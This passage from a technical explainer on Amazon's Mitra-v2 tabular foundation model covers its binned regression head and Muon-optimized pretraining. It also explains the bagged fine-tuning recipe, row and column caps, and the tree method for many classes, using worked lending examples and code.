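| $0–2,000 | $1,000 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| $2,000–4,000 | $3,000 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| $4,000–6,000 | $5,000 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| $6,000–8,000 | $7,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| $8,000–10,000 | $9,000 | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The point prediction is the mean of the midpoints, weighted by their probabilities. For loan A it is 0.50 × 1,000 + 0.10 × 3,000 + 0.05 × 5,000 + 0.10 × 7,000 + 0.25 × 9,000, or $4,000. Loan B has the same mean, but the standard deviation is about $3,400 for loan A and $1,600 for loan B. Loan A will probably result in either a small loss or a large one, and a loss near $4,000 is one of the less likely outcomes. Mitra-v1 could only have predicted $4,000 for both loans.

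AutoGluon's code for the regressor can return the full distribution and any quantiles the user requests. Tao and colleagues call the distribution calibrated, meaning that outcomes it gives a 10 per cent chance should happen about 10 per cent of the time. The benchmarks don't test this, because they score regression only by the error of the point prediction.

Cross-entropy ignores the order of the bins. If the true value is in bin 500, the penalty is the same whether the network put the rest of its probability on bin 501 or on bin 1. Amazon tried two objectives that account for distance: HL-Gauss, which spreads each target over neighbouring bins, and CRPS, which compares the predicted cumulative distribution with the true value. It also tried a head that predicts quantiles, and other ways of placing, embedding and decoding the bins. None of these improved accuracy.

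Qu reached a different conclusion about quantiles. TabICLv2 predicts 999 of them, and in preliminary experiments this worked better than squared error or the kind of bins that TabPFNv2 uses. The Mitra-v2 and TabICLv2 teams both abandoned training on a single number, but their networks differ in many ways, so the better replacement may depend on the rest of the design.

### Larger tables, and fewer of them

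The table below compares the two versions.

| | Mitra-v1 | Mitra-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers, width, attention heads | 12, 512, 4 | 12, 512, 4 |
| Parameters | 75.7 million | 75.7 million (classification), 76.7 million (regression) |
| Regression output | One number | 1,000 bins |
| Most support rows in pretraining | 512 | 5,120 |
| Query rows in pretraining | 128 | 1,280 |
| Most features in pretraining | 16 | 50 |
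| Generators | SCM and five tree generators | The same six and the Hybrid SCM |
| Main optimizer | AdamW | Muon |
| Updates to the weights | 22,000 | About 14,000, then 3,000 more for regression |
| Synthetic tables | 45 million | 28.7 million (classification), 34.8 million (regression) |
| Processors | 8 A100s | 32 H200s |

In each update, each of the 32 processors worked through 16 batches of four tables, for a total of 2,048 tables. Over 14,000 updates, that comes to 28.7 million tables. Tao and colleagues call this figure nominal because they didn't log everything needed for an exact count.

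The number of tables fell by more than a third, but the tables became much bigger. The largest tables used to train Mitra-v1 had 640 rows and 16 features, or 10,240 cells. The largest for Mitra-v2 had 6,400 rows and 50 features, or 320,000 cells, 31 times as many. The computation needed to compare rows grew even more, by a factor of about 310 for the largest tables, because it depends on the square of the number of rows.

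Mitra-v2 therefore had more data to learn from in total. Each training table has 1,280 hidden labels, up from 128 in Mitra-v1, so the classification run included about 37 billion predictions, compared with 5.8 billion for Mitra-v1. If the number of features is spread evenly between 1 and 50, an average table has about 100,000 cells and the whole run had 2.9 trillion. Mitra-v1's run had at most 0.46 trillion cells, the total if every table was the maximum size.

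TabICLv2 was trained on a similar number of tables, about 35 million, with a weight update after every 64 tables, or 550,000 updates in total. Most of the tables had 1,024 rows, and larger ones, with up to 60,000 rows, appeared only in two short stages at the end. For Mitra-v2, Amazon drew sizes between 160 and 5,120 support rows throughout training.

Mitra-v1 was trained on eight A100s for about 60 hours, or 480 processor-hours. TabICLv2 took 588 hours on the faster H100, which Qu equates to about twice as many on an A100. Tao and colleagues report that they can't recover the processor-hours or energy use for Mitra-v2 from their records, so its training can't be compared in the same way.

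### Muon

AdamW, the optimizer used to train Mitra-v1 and most other neural networks for tables, sets each weight's step size separately, based on that weight's recent gradients. *Muon* (Jordan, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced an optimizer of the same name that works on a whole matrix of weights at once. It keeps a running total of recent gradients, a matrix $M$ that is often much stronger in a few directions than in the others. Muon evens out these strengths before it changes the weights, so that the weaker directions also contribute to learning. The matrix $M$ factors into $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ holds the strengths, and Muon's step is close to $UV^\top$.

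Computing the factors exactly would be slow. The original version of Muon instead divides $M$ by its overall size to get $X$, and then repeats one calculation five times:

$$X \leftarrow 3.4445\,X - 4.7750\,(XX^\top)X + 2.0315\,(XX^\top)^2X$$

This changes the strengths but not the directions. If $M$ has two directions with strengths 10 and 1, the strengths become 0.995 and 0.0995 after the division, and 0.70 and 0.71 after five rounds, which nearly removes the tenfold difference.

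Amazon trains all the weight matrices except the output head with the Muon optimizer, and the remaining parameters with AdamW. The matrices inside the 12 layers hold nearly all the weights, so Muon updates almost the entire network.

Amazon didn't train a version of Mitra-v2 with AdamW to compare with Muon, but Qu compared the two optimizers on another tabular model, TabICLv2. Qu trained shortened versions of the model that each differed in one component, and tested them on 60 real datasets. Using Muon instead of AdamW raised the model's rating by about 100 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 64 per cent of comparisons against the AdamW version.

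That figure may be too favourable to Muon. The AdamW run used a maximum learning rate (the overall step size) of 0.0001, carried over from the first TabICL, while the Muon run used 0.0008. Qu's version of Muon also rescales its steps by matrix size, and PyTorch's documentation cites research in which Muon with this kind of adjustment could reuse AdamW's learning rate. AdamW might have done better with a rate chosen for the new model.

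Gorishniy, Rubachev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Benchmarking Optimizers for MLPs in Tabular Deep Learning* by tuning every optimizer separately. They compared 15 optimizers on 17 datasets with a plain feed-forward network, then tested Muon on four stronger designs. Across all five designs, Muon did significantly better than AdamW in 55 cases, significantly worse in 5, and tied in 25. The gains were small, averaging about 0.3 per cent of the score.

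Muon was also slower in these tests. Tuning runs took between 1.2 and 3 times as long as with AdamW, although Jordan and colleagues claim an overhead of less than 3 per cent. Gorishniy and colleagues trained each network from scratch on one real dataset and did not test tabular foundation models, so their result is only indirect evidence about Mitra-v2. Together with Qu's experiment, it suggests that Muon likely helped Mitra-v2, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

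### Training for longer

Amazon tried pretraining Mitra-v2 for longer and restarting pretraining from the released weights, but neither raised the benchmark rating. Mitra-v1 had similarly plateaued, improving little after about 18,000 updates, or 37 million tables.

During training, the rating goes up and down from one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) to the next, so the last checkpoint isn't necessarily the best. Tao and colleagues suggest searching for a good way to continue from a checkpoint instead of simply carrying on.

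They tested the idea with LLMZero, an AI agent that some of them had helped build to find training strategies for language models. The agent continues the training briefly, checks the results, changes settings such as the learning rate, and tries again. Over eight rounds, it found a continuation of 750 updates that raised the validation rating by 17.1 Elo. Continuing with the original settings brought no improvement at any length.

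The search started from a separate, weaker pretraining run, and even the improved checkpoint didn't outperform the released model. Some of the 17.1 points may be luck, because the search keeps whichever attempt scores best and the scores are noisy. Amazon has not yet reported a search from its strongest checkpoint, which would show whether the released model could be improved this way.

### Which change produced the gain?

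When Amazon scored both versions in the same pool of methods, Mitra-v2 rated about 400 Elo above Mitra-v1 on classification and 720 above it on regression. Tao and colleagues attribute the model's standing to "scaling the synthetic task distribution and the optimizer", but their experiments don't measure this because Amazon changed the table sizes, generators, optimizer, training set-up and checkpoint at once. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effects of these changes.

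For classification, the two networks have the same architecture and differ only in their weights, so the improvement must come from the training or from the way Amazon uses the network afterwards.

Some of Mitra-v2's improvement comes from how Amazon uses the network. With the weights fixed, using more support rows at prediction time raised its regression rating by 87.5 points. In a smaller classification test, using more support rows and limiting the number of columns together added about 64 points. Neither gain required further pretraining, although a network trained only on tables of up to 512 rows might not have benefited as much from the extra rows.

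Tao and colleagues also list the 1,000-bin head among the main sources of the regression gain. They give no rating for the new network with the old head, so the new head's share of the gain is unknown.

The best evidence on the rest comes from TabICLv2. Of the components Qu varied, the generator had the largest effect, larger than the 100 points for Muon. Training on larger tables also helped a great deal. On TALENT, a benchmark of 300 real datasets, TabICLv2's average rank improved from 9.94 to 5.69 after the first of the two stages with larger tables, and to 5.41 after the second. On datasets with more than 10,000 rows, it improved from 14.91 to 5.50 and then to 4.71. Those stages also involved extra training, but they increased the number of updates by only a tenth.

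If Mitra-v2 behaves similarly, the larger tables and the broader mixture of generators probably improved it more than Muon did. The effects may not simply add up, however. In Qu's experiments, the new network and the new generator helped only when used together. The old TabICL network did no better when trained with the new generator, and the new network trained with the old generator did worse than the original TabICL.

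The same finding casts doubt on Amazon's conclusion that "neither depth nor parameter count is the limiting factor". The evidence that 12 layers are enough comes from Mitra-v1, which was trained on small tables from a narrower set of generators. A deeper network might make better use of the new tables. Google's TabFM has about 21 times as many parameters as Mitra-v2 but only matches it on TabArena, so a model can reach this accuracy without being large, though a larger Mitra-v2 might still be more accurate.

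Eight training runs would settle much of this, one for each combination of old and new table sizes, generators and optimizers. Only Amazon can do these runs with the original data.

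## Fitting the model to a new table

Amazon has already pretrained the network, so a user only has to apply it to a new table. The quick way is to predict zero-shot, with the weights unchanged. The slower way is to fine-tune eight copies of the network on the table and average their predictions. Amazon produced all of its benchmark scores the slower way.

### Using the released package

The package that AutoGluon published with the weights, mitra-finetune, runs the benchmark recipe in four steps.

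1. Install the software. The package needs Python 3.11 to 3.13, AutoGluon 1.6 or later with its Mitra extra, TabArena's own package, and a graphics processor that supports CUDA, Nvidia's computing platform.
2. Download the classifier weights if the labels are categories, or the regressor weights if they are numbers. The package assumes classification unless the user sets `problem_type="regression"`.
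3. Pass the labelled rows to `fit`.
4. Pass the query rows to `predict_proba` for class probabilities, or to `predict` for classes or numbers.

For a lender, the whole program might look like this:

```python
from huggingface_hub import snapshot_download
from mitra_finetune import MitraFinetune

weights = snapshot_download("autogluon/mitra-classifier-2")
lender = MitraFinetune(checkpoint_dir=weights, eval_metric="roc_auc")
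lender.fit(past_loans, defaulted)
risk = lender.predict_proba(new_applicants)
```

The `eval_metric` setting sets the score the software uses to measure progress during fine-tuning. Amazon used AUC for two-class tables on the benchmark, but the package's default is log loss, so leaving the setting out gives a slightly different fit from the published one.

Nearly all the computation happens in the last line, because `fit` only stores the data. Each call to `predict` or `predict_proba` fine-tunes eight new copies, even if the labelled rows haven't changed, so collecting the query rows and scoring them in one call takes much less computation. Tao and colleagues describe fine-tuning as something a deployment does once per dataset, which would be true of a system that saved the fitted copies and reused them.

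In classification, one call for the class probabilities also gives the predicted class, which is the one with the highest probability. In regression, one call to `predict_distribution` returns both the full distribution and the point prediction, according to AutoGluon.

### Predicting zero-shot

Zero-shot prediction uses AutoGluon's ordinary interface instead of the package. The user chooses the Mitra model and sets `hf_model` to the name of the new classifier weights and `fine_tune` to `False`. This works only for classification, because the standard AutoGluon code is written for the first version's single-number regression output.

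Zero-shot prediction takes seconds. In an example from November 2026, AutoGluon loaded and set up Mitra-v1 in about 8 seconds for a table of 142 labelled wines, then predicted the classes of 36 more in 0.3 seconds. The Mitra-v2 classifier has the same architecture, so it should take about as long. By default, AutoGluon set aside 29 of the 142 wines to validate the model, leaving 113 for it to learn from.

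Setting `fine_tune` to `True` in AutoGluon does not reproduce Mitra-v2's published scores, because AutoGluon's defaults differ from the benchmark recipe. This setup uses the same weights with a different procedure, so a lower score would not contradict Amazon's figures.

### The recipe

Fine-tuning continues training the model on the user's own table, again hiding some labels and adjusting all the weights to predict them. It runs for 50 steps, compared with about 14,000 in pretraining. The learning rate rises over the first 10 steps to 0.00001, or to 0.000003 for a two-class table with at most 16,384 training rows.

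Tao and colleagues don't explain the lower rate for smaller two-class tables, but it probably guards against overfitting. The network has enough weights to memorise chance patterns in a few thousand rows, and brief training in small steps keeps it close to what it learned in pretraining. The recipe also applies a weight decay of 0.3, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. At such low learning rates, the usual formula gives a total shrinkage of at most about 0.015 per cent, so the decay can't have much effect.

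Amazon's developers chose these settings by experiment on one checkpoint, then confirmed them on a later checkpoint from the same pretraining run and on a held-out part of the evaluation data. The same rules apply to every dataset. Choosing settings separately for each dataset gave higher scores, but Tao and colleagues rejected this because it amounts to tuning on the benchmark.

The software fine-tunes eight copies of the model by bagging. It divides the labelled rows into eight equal parts, or folds, and trains each copy on seven of them. It uses the eighth, the copy's held-out fold, to check progress and decide which version of the weights to keep. Every copy starts from the same pretrained weights but has a different held-out fold, so the copies make somewhat different errors, and averaging their predictions cancels some of these errors.

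Bagging also makes a separate validation set unnecessary. Each labelled row is in one copy's held-out fold, so that copy can predict the row without having trained on it. Zhang and colleagues found that Mitra-v1 had an Elo rating of 1135 with bagging, compared with 1124 when fine-tuned with a simpler form of averaging. The confidence intervals were about 4 points either way, so the gain is small but probably real.

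### Putting the held-out fold back

After the fit, when each copy predicts for the query rows, it can use support rows from all eight folds, including the one held out from its training. An in-context model can use these extra rows without refitting.

The rule does not leak test labels into the network, because the held-out fold is part of the labelled table. The TabArena benchmark first sets aside a third of the rows as a test set, and the software makes its eight folds from the other two thirds.

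The package finishes validating each copy on its held-out fold before adding that fold to the support rows. This prevents a leak, because the support rows would otherwise include the labels the copy is being tested on. Each copy therefore has fewer support rows during validation than it will have later, which makes the validation scores slightly pessimistic. But the package also uses the held-out fold to choose each copy's weights, which makes the scores slightly optimistic.

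Tao and colleagues estimate that the rule adds about 11 Elo on regression, which corresponds to winning 52 per cent of comparisons against the same system without it. They also credit the rule with most of the gain from a late set of changes for large classification tables.

### An example with 40,000 loans

Suppose a lender has records of 40,000 past loans, 10,000 of which ended in default. The table below shows how the software would use these records, and a smaller lender's for comparison.

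| | 40,000 loans | 8,000 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Loans that each copy trains on | 35,000 | 7,000 |
| Loans in its held-out fold | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Support rows at one time in fine-tuning | At most 16,384 | Fewer than 7,000 |
| Support rows in prediction | 16,384, drawn from all 40,000 | All 8,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.000003 |

Mitra-v2 uses at most 16,384 support rows for two-class tables, in both fine-tuning and prediction. For the larger lender, putting back the held-out fold raises the number of rows available for support from 35,000 to 40,000, but not the number used. For the smaller lender, it gives each copy 1,000 more rows.

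For one new applicant, the eight copies might give default probabilities of 0.62, 0.58, 0.71, 0.66, 0.60, 0.64, 0.55 and 0.68. The software takes the plain average, 0.63. In regression, it combines the eight predicted distributions into one with equal weights.

When a two-class table is over the cap, the software tries to balance the classes in the support rows it draws for prediction. Each of the larger lender's copies would get 8,192 defaults and 8,192 repaid loans. A random draw would include only about 4,100 defaults, and far fewer if defaults were rare, which is probably why Amazon balances the classes.

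However, balancing may distort the probabilities. Half of the support rows are now defaults, compared with a quarter of the lender's loans. If the network's predictions reflected this higher proportion, the odds of default would be tripled, and a prediction of 0.63 would correspond to a true probability of about 0.36. The benchmark would not detect this, because it scores two-class tables by AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks the applicants. AutoGluon describes no correction in the package. The distortion doesn't matter if the lender only wants to rank applicants, but a lender who uses the probabilities to set interest rates should first compare them with actual default rates.

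### Time and hardware

Fine-tuning the copies and then predicting took a median of 8.8 minutes per classification dataset on TabArena and 9.6 minutes per regression dataset, according to Tao and colleagues. The mean for classification was about 18 minutes because a few datasets took much longer. The slowest, a dataset on truck failures called APSFailure, took about 1.4 hours. The benchmark's one-hour limit covers the fit but not the prediction. Amazon measured the classification times on an H100, an expensive data-centre processor, and cheaper ones would probably be slower.

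A lender who scored new applicants once a day at the median speed would use about 54 hours of processor time a year, mostly to repeat the fine-tuning.

The benchmark runs also limited fine-tuning to 250 seconds per copy and, if the hour ran out, kept whichever copies were ready, so the score for a very large table may come from fewer than eight copies. Both controls are in the package but off by default, so anyone trying to reproduce the published scores has to switch them on.

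Installing flash-attention, an optional component, speeds up the calculation, so the software can fit more fine-tuning steps into a limited time. Without it, the package uses a slower method, which Amazon also used to calibrate the benchmark results.

Prediction can take a significant share of the time when there are many query rows. The package handles up to 16,384 of them at once, so 100,000 applicants need seven batches. By default, each copy processes its support rows again for every batch. With the support cache turned on, each copy processes them once per call and reuses the results. This is mathematically exact because support rows never attend to query rows, so their representations are the same in every batch.

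In AutoGluon's tests of an earlier Mitra checkpoint, the cache made prediction about five times as fast and cut the total time by a fifth on a large benchmark task. If both figures describe the same task, prediction took about a quarter of the total time without the cache. The cache doesn't speed up fine-tuning, and it saves almost nothing when all the query rows fit in one batch.

### Is fine-tuning worth the time?

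By default, adapting Mitra-v2 to a new table takes eight short fine-tuning runs, which produce eight altered copies of the network with about 600 million weights in total. Tao and colleagues leave a preset that needs less compute, either zero-shot or with fewer copies, to future work. Amazon has not published a zero-shot score for the model.

The closest evidence comes from Mitra-v1, which Zhang and colleagues tested both ways. The table gives its Elo ratings, which are comparable only within a column because each column uses a different pool of methods.

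| Use of Mitra-v1 | Classification, 137 datasets | Regression, 10 datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, one prediction | 1015 | 963 |
| Zero-shot, average of 32 predictions | 1046 | 1008 |
| Fine-tuned, with averaging | 1136 | 1140 |

The 32 predictions come from the same weights, but the software shuffles the features and classes or transforms the features before each one. Averaging the predictions helped somewhat, and fine-tuning helped much more. The fine-tuned version would win about 63 per cent of comparisons with the averaged zero-shot version on classification, and 68 per cent on regression. The absolute gain was modest, with average classification accuracy rising from 0.847 to 0.858.

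Fine-tuning helped Mitra-v1 most on larger tables. It added 65 and 55 points to the averaged zero-shot rating on two collections of classification datasets with at most 3,000 rows and 100 features, and 209 points on a third collection with up to 10,000 rows and 500 features. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Mitra-v1 had a lot to gain because it was pretrained only on narrow tables. Amazon pretrained Mitra-v2 on wider and longer tables. If that explanation is right, Mitra-v2 should need fine-tuning less, and its zero-shot predictions may be closer to the published scores than Mitra-v1's were.

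Fine-tuning has helped other models less, or made them less accurate. In the same experiments, it lowered TabPFNv2's rating from 1107 to 1085 on classification and from 1090 to 1023 on regression. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning for Tabular Foundation Models*, Tanna, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of adapting six models to classification datasets. Conventional fine-tuning of all the weights often hurt performance. On 155 datasets from TALENT, it reduced TabICL's accuracy from 0.847 to 0.767 and made its probabilities less reliable, while TabPFN's accuracy fell only from 0.851 to 0.846. They recommend zero-shot prediction for tables with fewer than 1,000 rows, where most of the models overfitted.

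A second method, which trained the models on support and query rows as in pretraining, did better, and most of the models stayed much closer to their zero-shot accuracy. Mitra-v2's recipe resembles this method more than the conventional one, so the worst results probably don't apply to it. The warning about small tables may still apply, since eight copies can all overfit the same few hundred rows.

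Tanna and colleagues also included Mitra-v1, but their figures for it are hard to believe. They report a zero-shot accuracy of 0.315 on 27 datasets from the TabZilla collection, where every other model scored above 0.83. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.858 on 75 datasets from the same collection. The most likely explanation is a fault in the set-up, so the large improvement that Tanna and colleagues found after fine-tuning Mitra is weak evidence that fine-tuning helps.

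A model doesn't need fine-tuning to reach the top of TabArena. *TabFM* (Kong, Louidor Ilan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's model ranks first among zero-shot models there, and in Amazon's ranking it ties with the fine-tuned Mitra-v2. With Mitra-v2, a user who has a small table or little time can reasonably start with zero-shot prediction. Only the full recipe has published results, so anyone who wants the accuracy Amazon advertises should use it.

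### Common mistakes

Some of these mistakes cause an error message, but others just give worse or slower predictions.

| Mistake | How it shows | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing Mitra in AutoGluon without naming the new weights | Predictions come from the 2025 model | Set `hf_model` to the Mitra-v2 classifier |
| Using AutoGluon's Mitra on a table with over 10,000 rows, 500 features or 10 classes | AutoGluon skips Mitra, which is missing from the list of fitted models | Use mitra-finetune |
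| Loading the regressor weights in standard AutoGluon | The weights don't match the output stage that AutoGluon expects | Use mitra-finetune |
| Turning each category into its own yes-or-no column | Accuracy drops, as Amazon found in its own tests | Leave categorical columns as they are |
| Calling `predict` after `predict_proba` | The run takes twice as long | Take the class with the highest probability |
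| Installing the package straight from its repository with pip | The installation fails | Download the repository first, or use the installer uv |
| Reusing old AutoGluon settings that begin with `state_dict_` | The settings no longer work, because version 1.6 removed them | Load custom weights through `hf_model` |
| Installing flash-attention built for another version of PyTorch | Flash-attention may not load, and fine-tuning runs more slowly | Install the PyTorch version that it was built for |

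## Handling large tables, wide tables and many classes

Amazon pretrained Mitra-v2 on tables with at most 5,120 support rows, 50 features and ten classes. Many real tables are larger, but extra rows and columns don't require a new network because attention works on any number of cells. Extra classes are harder to handle because the classifier's output head produces only ten scores. The released software handles all three cases without further pretraining, although it still fine-tunes the weights on the user's table.

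| | Most in pretraining | Most in prediction | What happens to larger tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support rows | 5,120 | 16,384 for two classes, 32,768 for other tasks | The software draws a sample |
| Columns | 50 | Usually 256 | The software selects or combines columns |
| Classes | 10 | 10 in each step | The software splits the task into several smaller ones |

### How many rows the model uses

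The support cap is the largest number of support rows the model may use at one time. In fine-tuning, it is 16,384 for classification and 20,480 for regression. In prediction, it can rise to 32,768, or 6.4 times the pretraining maximum, for regression and for tables with three or more classes.

Two-class tables have a lower cap in prediction, 16,384 rows, to save time. On the largest of these tables, a higher cap slowed the copies so much that the benchmark's one-hour limit cut some copies off. According to Tao and colleagues, this reduced accuracy more than the extra rows improved it. A user with no such time limit may do better with a higher cap.

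To measure the effect of the cap, Tao and colleagues varied it from 512 to 32,768 rows at prediction time and kept everything else the same, including the fine-tuning limit of 8,192 support rows. They used one split from each of twelve TabArena datasets: the six largest for classification, with 20,000 to 100,000 training rows, and the six largest for regression, with 9,200 to 36,000.

| | Classification | Regression |
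|---|---|---|
| Fall in error from 512 to 32,768 rows | 28% | 21% |
| Share of that fall already reached at 8,192 rows | 94% | 92% |
| Extra running time at 8,192 rows | 3% | 1% |
| Extra running time at 32,768 rows | 25% | 9% |

The results varied widely between datasets. On a dataset about airline passengers' satisfaction, the error fell by 66 per cent and was still falling at 32,768 rows. On one about food delivery times, it fell by only 3 per cent and levelled off at about 2,048 rows. Running time increased most on the airline dataset, by 41 per cent. All the extra time comes from prediction, because the cap in this test doesn't affect fine-tuning.

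The results suggest that 8,192 rows are nearly enough, but this is partly because some of the tables had few rows left to add. Each copy could use only seven eighths of the training rows in this test, which was about 8,050 rows for a table with 9,200 and only about 31,500 for the largest regression table. On a table with several hundred thousand rows, 8,192 might provide a smaller share of the possible gain.

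For tables like the ones tested, a lender who needs faster predictions could lower the cap to 8,192 and expect about 2 per cent more error.

### Why much longer inputs lowered accuracy

Raising the row cap doesn't always help, although error was still falling on some tables at 32,768 rows. Amazon tested a classification cap well above the released value, computing attention in pieces so that memory was not a constraint. Accuracy dropped, and it dropped sharply on a few datasets. Tao and colleagues conclude that the model can't use support sets much longer than those it was fine-tuned on.

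The two results are compatible. The sweep stopped at four times the fine-tuning length and included only the largest datasets of each kind, while the other experiment went beyond that length. More rows add information but also make it harder for the network to focus on the relevant ones, and beyond some length this difficulty can outweigh the added information.

Qu calls this problem attention fading. The attention weights over all the support rows add up to 1, so each additional row takes a little weight from the others. Suppose one past applicant closely resembles a new one and has an attention score of 8, while all the others score 0. With $n$ support rows, the weight on the similar applicant is

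$$\frac{e^8}{e^8 + n - 1}$$

This figure falls from 37 per cent with 5,120 rows to 8 per cent with 32,768 and 3 per cent with 100,000. The dilution does little harm if the number of similar applicants grows with the table. If only a few rows matter, the network may fail to pick them out, which could explain why results got much worse on only some of Amazon's datasets.

TabICLv2 counters the fading by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows roughly with the logarithm of $n$. In the example, if such a factor left the weight at 37 per cent with 5,120 rows, it would still give 34 per cent with 32,768. Qu tested the method on an artificial task with one relevant row hidden among up to 15,000 others. TabICLv2's version stayed at 100 per cent accuracy, while ordinary attention became less accurate.

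Mitra-v2 uses ordinary attention. Amazon tried scaling the attention scores with the number of support rows at prediction time, but found no reliable gain. TabICLv2 learns its scaling during pretraining, which may be why scaling works better in that model.

Fine-tuning on more rows didn't solve the problem either. A higher fine-tuning cap looked good on a single split but gained less than one Elo point in the full evaluation, and the software ran out of memory when Amazon combined it with an even higher cap for prediction. Tao and colleagues expect more support rows to help on the largest tables, which is plausible for the airline data, but the released network can't use many more rows reliably.

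The best cap varies from table to table. Amazon didn't tune it for each benchmark dataset, but a lender can legitimately choose its own cap by comparing several on past loans set aside for validation.

### Accuracy on tables with many rows

Unlike earlier configurations, the released Mitra-v2 is not weaker on large tables. Its average rank is 5.3 on the ten TabArena classification datasets with at least 10,000 training rows, compared with 6.8 on the 28 smaller ones. It is the best method on some of the large datasets, including SDSS17 (52,000 training rows), but TabFM beats it on six of the ten.

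TabArena's largest training tables have about 100,000 rows, and there is little evidence of how Mitra-v2 performs on larger ones. On a two-class table with a million rows, each copy would base its predictions on 1.6 per cent of the rows.

Boosted trees have no such cap. In *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML*, Rubachev, Lazarev and Babenko (2026) trained several kinds of model on eight tasks, with between 10,000 and about ten million rows. Boosted trees and conventional neural networks improved with more rows on most tasks, and on many of them they kept improving up to the largest sizes.

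Tabular foundation models were less predictable. Some improved up to about a million rows, but on three of the eight tasks, the accuracy of some models levelled off or fell as they received more rows. TabPFN-3.5 and NVIDIA's Kumo models gained more consistently than TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, even though the latter two scale their attention scores with table size. Most of the test rows came from a later period than the training rows, so some of the decline may be due to outdated data as well as input length. Rubachev and colleagues did not test Mitra-v2.

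Other developers have tried to avoid discarding rows. *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports tests on tables of up to a million rows with 200 features. Prior Labs' *Introducing Scaling Mode for TabPFN* (2025) reports that, on tables with one to ten million rows, a method that uses all the rows did much better than a plain sample of 50,000 rows. The company used its own private datasets and did not explain the method, so this is only weak evidence that Mitra-v2's sampling loses accuracy.

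Selecting rows by relevance instead of at random might also help. *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (Ning, Biloš and colleagues, 2026) used TabPFN-3's attention weights to pick relevant rows for each group of queries. Compared with random samples of the same size, these rows reduced log loss by 65 per cent on one large dataset and 91 per cent on another, but by only 3 to 4 per cent on a third.

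On a fourth dataset, the method failed badly. Log loss rose from 0.015 with all the rows to 0.230 with the chosen rows, while random samples of the same size gave 0.016. The rare class made up 1.7 per cent of the training rows but typically about 40 per cent of the chosen ones. Restoring the original proportions reduced log loss only to 0.127 and made the ranking of cases much worse, so class balance was not the only problem. Many queries had also received the same few rows.

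Amazon tried selecting rows by clustering and by stratified sampling without success, and this sometimes reduced accuracy. Mitra-v2 therefore samples rows at random, except that it balances the classes in two-class tables.

### Reducing wide tables to 256 columns

Tables with up to 256 columns go into the network unchanged, even though the tables used in pretraining had no more than 50. For wider tables, the software uses one method for classification and another for regression.

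For classification, it scores each column separately and keeps the best 256. The score is the F-statistic, which compares how far apart the classes are with how much the values vary within each class:

$$F = \frac{\sum_k n_k(\bar{x}_k - \bar{x})^2 / (C-1)}{\sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i - \bar{x}_k)^2 / (n-C)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of training rows, $C$ is the number of classes, $n_k$ and $\bar{x}_k$ are the size and mean of class $k$, and $\bar{x}$ is the overall mean. For the five labelled applicants in the introduction, $F$ is 14.1 for income, 4.7 for years in job and 1.8 for debt. If the software could keep only two columns, it would discard debt.

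That could be a mistake. Debt alone separates these applicants poorly, because applicant 5 owed $15,000 and repaid while applicant 4 owed $12,000 and defaulted. But debt as a share of income separates them perfectly. Amazon uses SelectKBest, a function from the scikit-learn software library that relies on univariate tests, which examine one column at a time and can miss columns that matter only in combination.

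For regression, the software replaces the columns with 256 new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals. It finds the weights by a truncated singular value decomposition. If $X$ is the table of training features, then

$$X \approx U_{256}\,\Sigma_{256}\,V_{256}^\top$$

where $V_{256}$ holds the weights for the 256 strongest patterns in the table. A row $x$ becomes $V_{256}^\top x$. This can preserve information that is spread over many related columns. However, it ignores the labels, so it may lose a column that varies little but predicts the target well.

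The software computes both reductions from the training rows alone and applies them unchanged to the query rows, so the test data can't influence them.

In classification, but not in regression, the software skips the selection if most of the columns hold categories or yes-or-no values. Tao and colleagues explain that cutting such tables to 256 columns would discard useful information. Without the selection, the network receives every column, perhaps thousands, and takes longer to run.

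Ning and colleagues provide independent evidence that the value of column selection depends on the table. They ranked columns by their importance in a boosted-tree model, gave TabPFN-3 only the top ones and compared the results with its default method, which samples columns. Error fell by 30 to 67 per cent on three wide tables of genomic, mass-spectrometry and text data, but rose slightly on three of four tables of molecular or image data. Selection probably helps most when a few columns carry most of the information. Unlike the F-statistic, their ranking can account for combinations of columns, but Amazon found that the other selection methods it tried did no better on Mitra-v2.

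### Splitting many classes into groups

If a table has more than ten classes, the software arranges them in a tree. It shuffles the $C$ classes, divides them into

$$g = \min(\lceil C/10 \rceil,\, 10)$$

groups of nearly equal size, and uses Mitra-v2 once to predict the group (the root) and once within each group to predict the class (the leaves). The brackets mean rounding up. The probability of class $c$ in group $G$ is

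$$P(c \mid x) = P_{\text{root}}(G \mid x) \times P_{\text{leaf}}(c \mid x, G)$$

Suppose a bank wants to sort card payments into 35 spending categories. The formula gives four groups, three with nine categories and one with eight. For one payment, the results might look like this:

| Group | Root probability | Likeliest category in the group | Leaf probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | Groceries | 0.70 | 0.42 |
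| B | 0.25 | Fuel | 0.90 | 0.225 |
| C | 0.10 | Rent | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| D | 0.05 | Travel | 0.80 | 0.04 |

The software predicts groceries. The leaf for group B gives fuel a higher probability, 0.90, but that figure assumes the payment belongs to group B, to which the root assigns a low probability.

With 250 classes, the formula gives ten groups of 25, which are still too large for one output head. The software therefore splits each group in the same way into three groups of eight or nine. Each class probability is then a product of three numbers, such as 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.36. The software adds this extra level whenever there are more than 100 classes.

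The number of classifiers grows quickly with the number of classes. A tree for 35 classes needs five classifiers (one root and four leaves), while a tree for 250 classes needs 41 (one root, ten in the middle and 30 leaves). Each of the eight bagged copies has its own tree. The leaves may also have few rows to learn from. If 5,000 rows are spread evenly over 250 classes, a leaf with eight classes has about 160 rows, the fewest that Amazon used in pretraining.

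Because the groups are random, one might combine groceries with travel and rent, and the root then has to recognise a category with no natural meaning. Each copy shuffles the classes differently, so averaging the eight trees reduces the effect of any one poor grouping. The method seems to work well, since Mitra-v2 ranked first on the twelve TALENT datasets with more than ten classes.

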